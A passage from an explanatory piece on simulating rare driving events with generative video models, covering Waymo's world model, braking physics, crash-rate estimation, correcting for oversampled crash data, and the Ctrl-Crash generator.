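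Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Engineers can change a scene with a written prompt, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or give the car a different route. This lets them test whether a car that yielded in a recorded drive could safely have gone ahead. Waymo says that simulators that reconstruct a scene from recorded images fail when the new route departs too far from the old one, while its model can generate the missing views. The model also converts ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar (laser distance measurement) data that a Waymo car would have received. Waymo presents the model as a way to prepare its driving software for rare dangers and to set a more rigorous safety benchmark.

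Much of this case is sound. General video contains more elephants than Waymo's recordings do, and a simulated elephant can test whether the software detects a large, unfamiliar obstacle and stops, even if the elephant's gait is slightly wrong. Simulating lidar is harder because ordinary video contains no lidar data. The model has to learn from Waymo's own drives how scenes appear to the sensor, then apply this to objects that those drives may never have included.

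### Whether a rare event behaves correctly

Other tests depend heavily on physics. A car travelling at speed v on a surface with friction coefficient μ needs a braking distance of about

v² / (2μg),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 15 m/s (34 miles per hour), that is 16 metres on a dry road with a coefficient of 0.7, and 57 metres on snow with a coefficient of 0.2. If a prompt adds snow to a scene but the car ahead still stops in 16 metres, the video may look perfectly convincing. This is a realistic concern, since the PhysResponse tests described earlier found that ten video models barely responded to the strength of gravity requested in a prompt.

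Waymo's announcement includes examples but no measurements of how accurately objects move. Developers could test this by starting the model from the opening seconds of a real near miss that it had not trained on, supplying the actual driving commands, and comparing the predicted movements with the recorded ones. They could also compare predicted braking on snow with measurements from a test track. These tests could not cover every rare event, but good results on the events that can be measured would make the model's predictions of the others more credible.

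Frequency is a separate problem, because engineers choose which events to generate. A thousand simulated encounters with wrong-way drivers can show how often the policy crashes in such encounters, but not how often they occur. The overall rate is

crashes per mile = sum over events of (events per mile) × (probability of a crash in that event).

Suppose the policy crashes in 2% of simulated encounters with a wrong-way driver. The same simulation result would mean 0.02 crashes per million miles from these encounters if a car meets a wrong-way driver every million miles, but 0.2 if it meets one every 100,000 miles. The higher figure is close to the rate of serious crashes for human drivers in Waymo's cities.

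Road records can supply the missing frequencies for events that happen occasionally. If a fleet has driven 271 million miles without encountering an event, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.1 per 100 million miles for that event. The limit applies only while the fleet keeps driving in similar places and conditions, so it would not apply after a move to a snowier city.

In earlier research, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the simulated crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. Because Waymo used real crashes, it didn't have to invent the mix of events, and that mix reflects local roads. But crashes between human drivers can't include new kinds of mistakes that only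 a robotaxi would make.

### Oversampling crashes and correcting the result

Even when a developer has some crash recordings, a model may learn little from them. If one driving clip in 10,000 contains a crash and the model trains on batches of 100 clips, only about one batch in 100 includes a crash. Developers can instead oversample the crashes so that they make up one training clip in ten, or about ten per batch. Yang and colleagues used the same technique for turns, sampling them at five times the usual rate because turning is harder to predict than driving straight ahead.

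In this example, oversampling would repeat each of the 100 crash recordings about 1,000 times in a million draws, so the model might memorise them. Simulated crashes can add variety, but they distort the probabilities in the same way if they raise the share of crashes to one in ten.

A model that learns this training mix perfectly will predict crashes 1,000 times too often on average. A planner that believed it would hardly dare to leave the car park. To correct the error, give each outcome a weight equal to its true share divided by its share of the training data:

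- crash: 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001
- no crash: 0.9999 / 0.9 = 1.111

If 100 of 1,000 typical rollouts end in a crash, the corrected rate is

(100 × 0.001) / (100 × 0.001 + 900 × 1.111) = 0.1 / 1,000,

which is 1 in 10,000, as it should be.

The same weights correct the prediction for a single scene by multiplying the odds of a crash by 0.001 / 1.111, or about 0.0009. A predicted probability of 10% becomes 0.01%, 90% becomes 0.8%, and 99.9% becomes 47%. A crash is therefore the likelier outcome only if the original prediction is slightly above 99.9% or higher.

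Training on the oversampled data and correcting the predictions afterwards preserves the extra emphasis on crashes. Applying the weights to the training loss instead would reduce crashes to their original one ten-thousandth of the total weight and remove much of that emphasis.

The correction assumes that the crashes in the training data are typical of real ones. If a developer oversamples mainly rear-end collisions, each type of crash needs its own weight. The developer also has to know the true rate, and for a rare event the records may give only an upper limit. When crashes are this rare, assuming a rate ten times too high makes most of the corrected probabilities about ten times too high.

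As with failures added to robot data, such a correction is unnecessary when the model receives the oversampled action as an input. ReSim can therefore train on far more reckless steering than real traffic contains, as long as the model is also given the car's path. Yang and colleagues hid the path in half of the NAVSIM examples so that the model would also learn to predict normal driving without one. They never hid it in the CARLA examples, because the model might have learned that cars often swerve for no reason.

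### Generating crashes to order

Online dashcam videos are another source of crashes, though nobody knows how many drives without a crash took place for each one recorded. In *Ctrl-Crash*, Gosselin, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a crash generator on about 7,500 such videos, selected from a collection of 11,727. They first fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion on the videos, then added a network that also accepts boxes marking where the road users are in each frame and a label for the type of crash, such as a collision between the camera car and another vehicle, or for no crash. The model generates 25 frames, or about four seconds of video, from one image.

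Crash recordings seem to matter a great deal for simulating collisions. Gosselin and colleagues asked general video models to generate crashes. In a video from NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict1, the back of a car rose into the air and torn metal turned into another vehicle. OpenAI's Sora generated a car that changed shape as it spun. Ctrl-V, a driving model without specialised crash training, made one of two colliding cars vanish on impact. These models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may do better, but the examples show that broad training on video does not guarantee believable collisions.

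Ctrl-Crash scored 449.5 on a measure of how much a set of generated videos differs from a set of real crash videos, compared with 517.1 for Ctrl-V and 1,321 for AVD2, another 2025 crash generator. Forty students also ranked its videos above those of AVD2 and an older generator, DrivingGen, for physical realism and visual quality. Neither test measured whether the cars moved correctly for their speeds and masses. The model also relies on flat boxes, which give little information about the direction a car is facing, and Gosselin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes spinning cars less realistic.

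The user can keep the same opening and request a different type of crash, which is useful for producing varied examples, such as training data for a collision detector. But because the user chooses the outcome, the model doesn't predict whether a crash will happen. It learns p(video | opening, crash type), while testing a driving policy requires p(crash | opening, actions). Requesting a collision steers the model toward generating one, even from an opening in which any competent driver would have stopped in time.

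The training videos also lack crashes in which a car hits a pedestrian, which are among those a driving policy most needs to avoid. Gosselin and colleagues excluded scenes with visible people so that the model would not generate violent content, a sensible precaution for a model that anyone can use.
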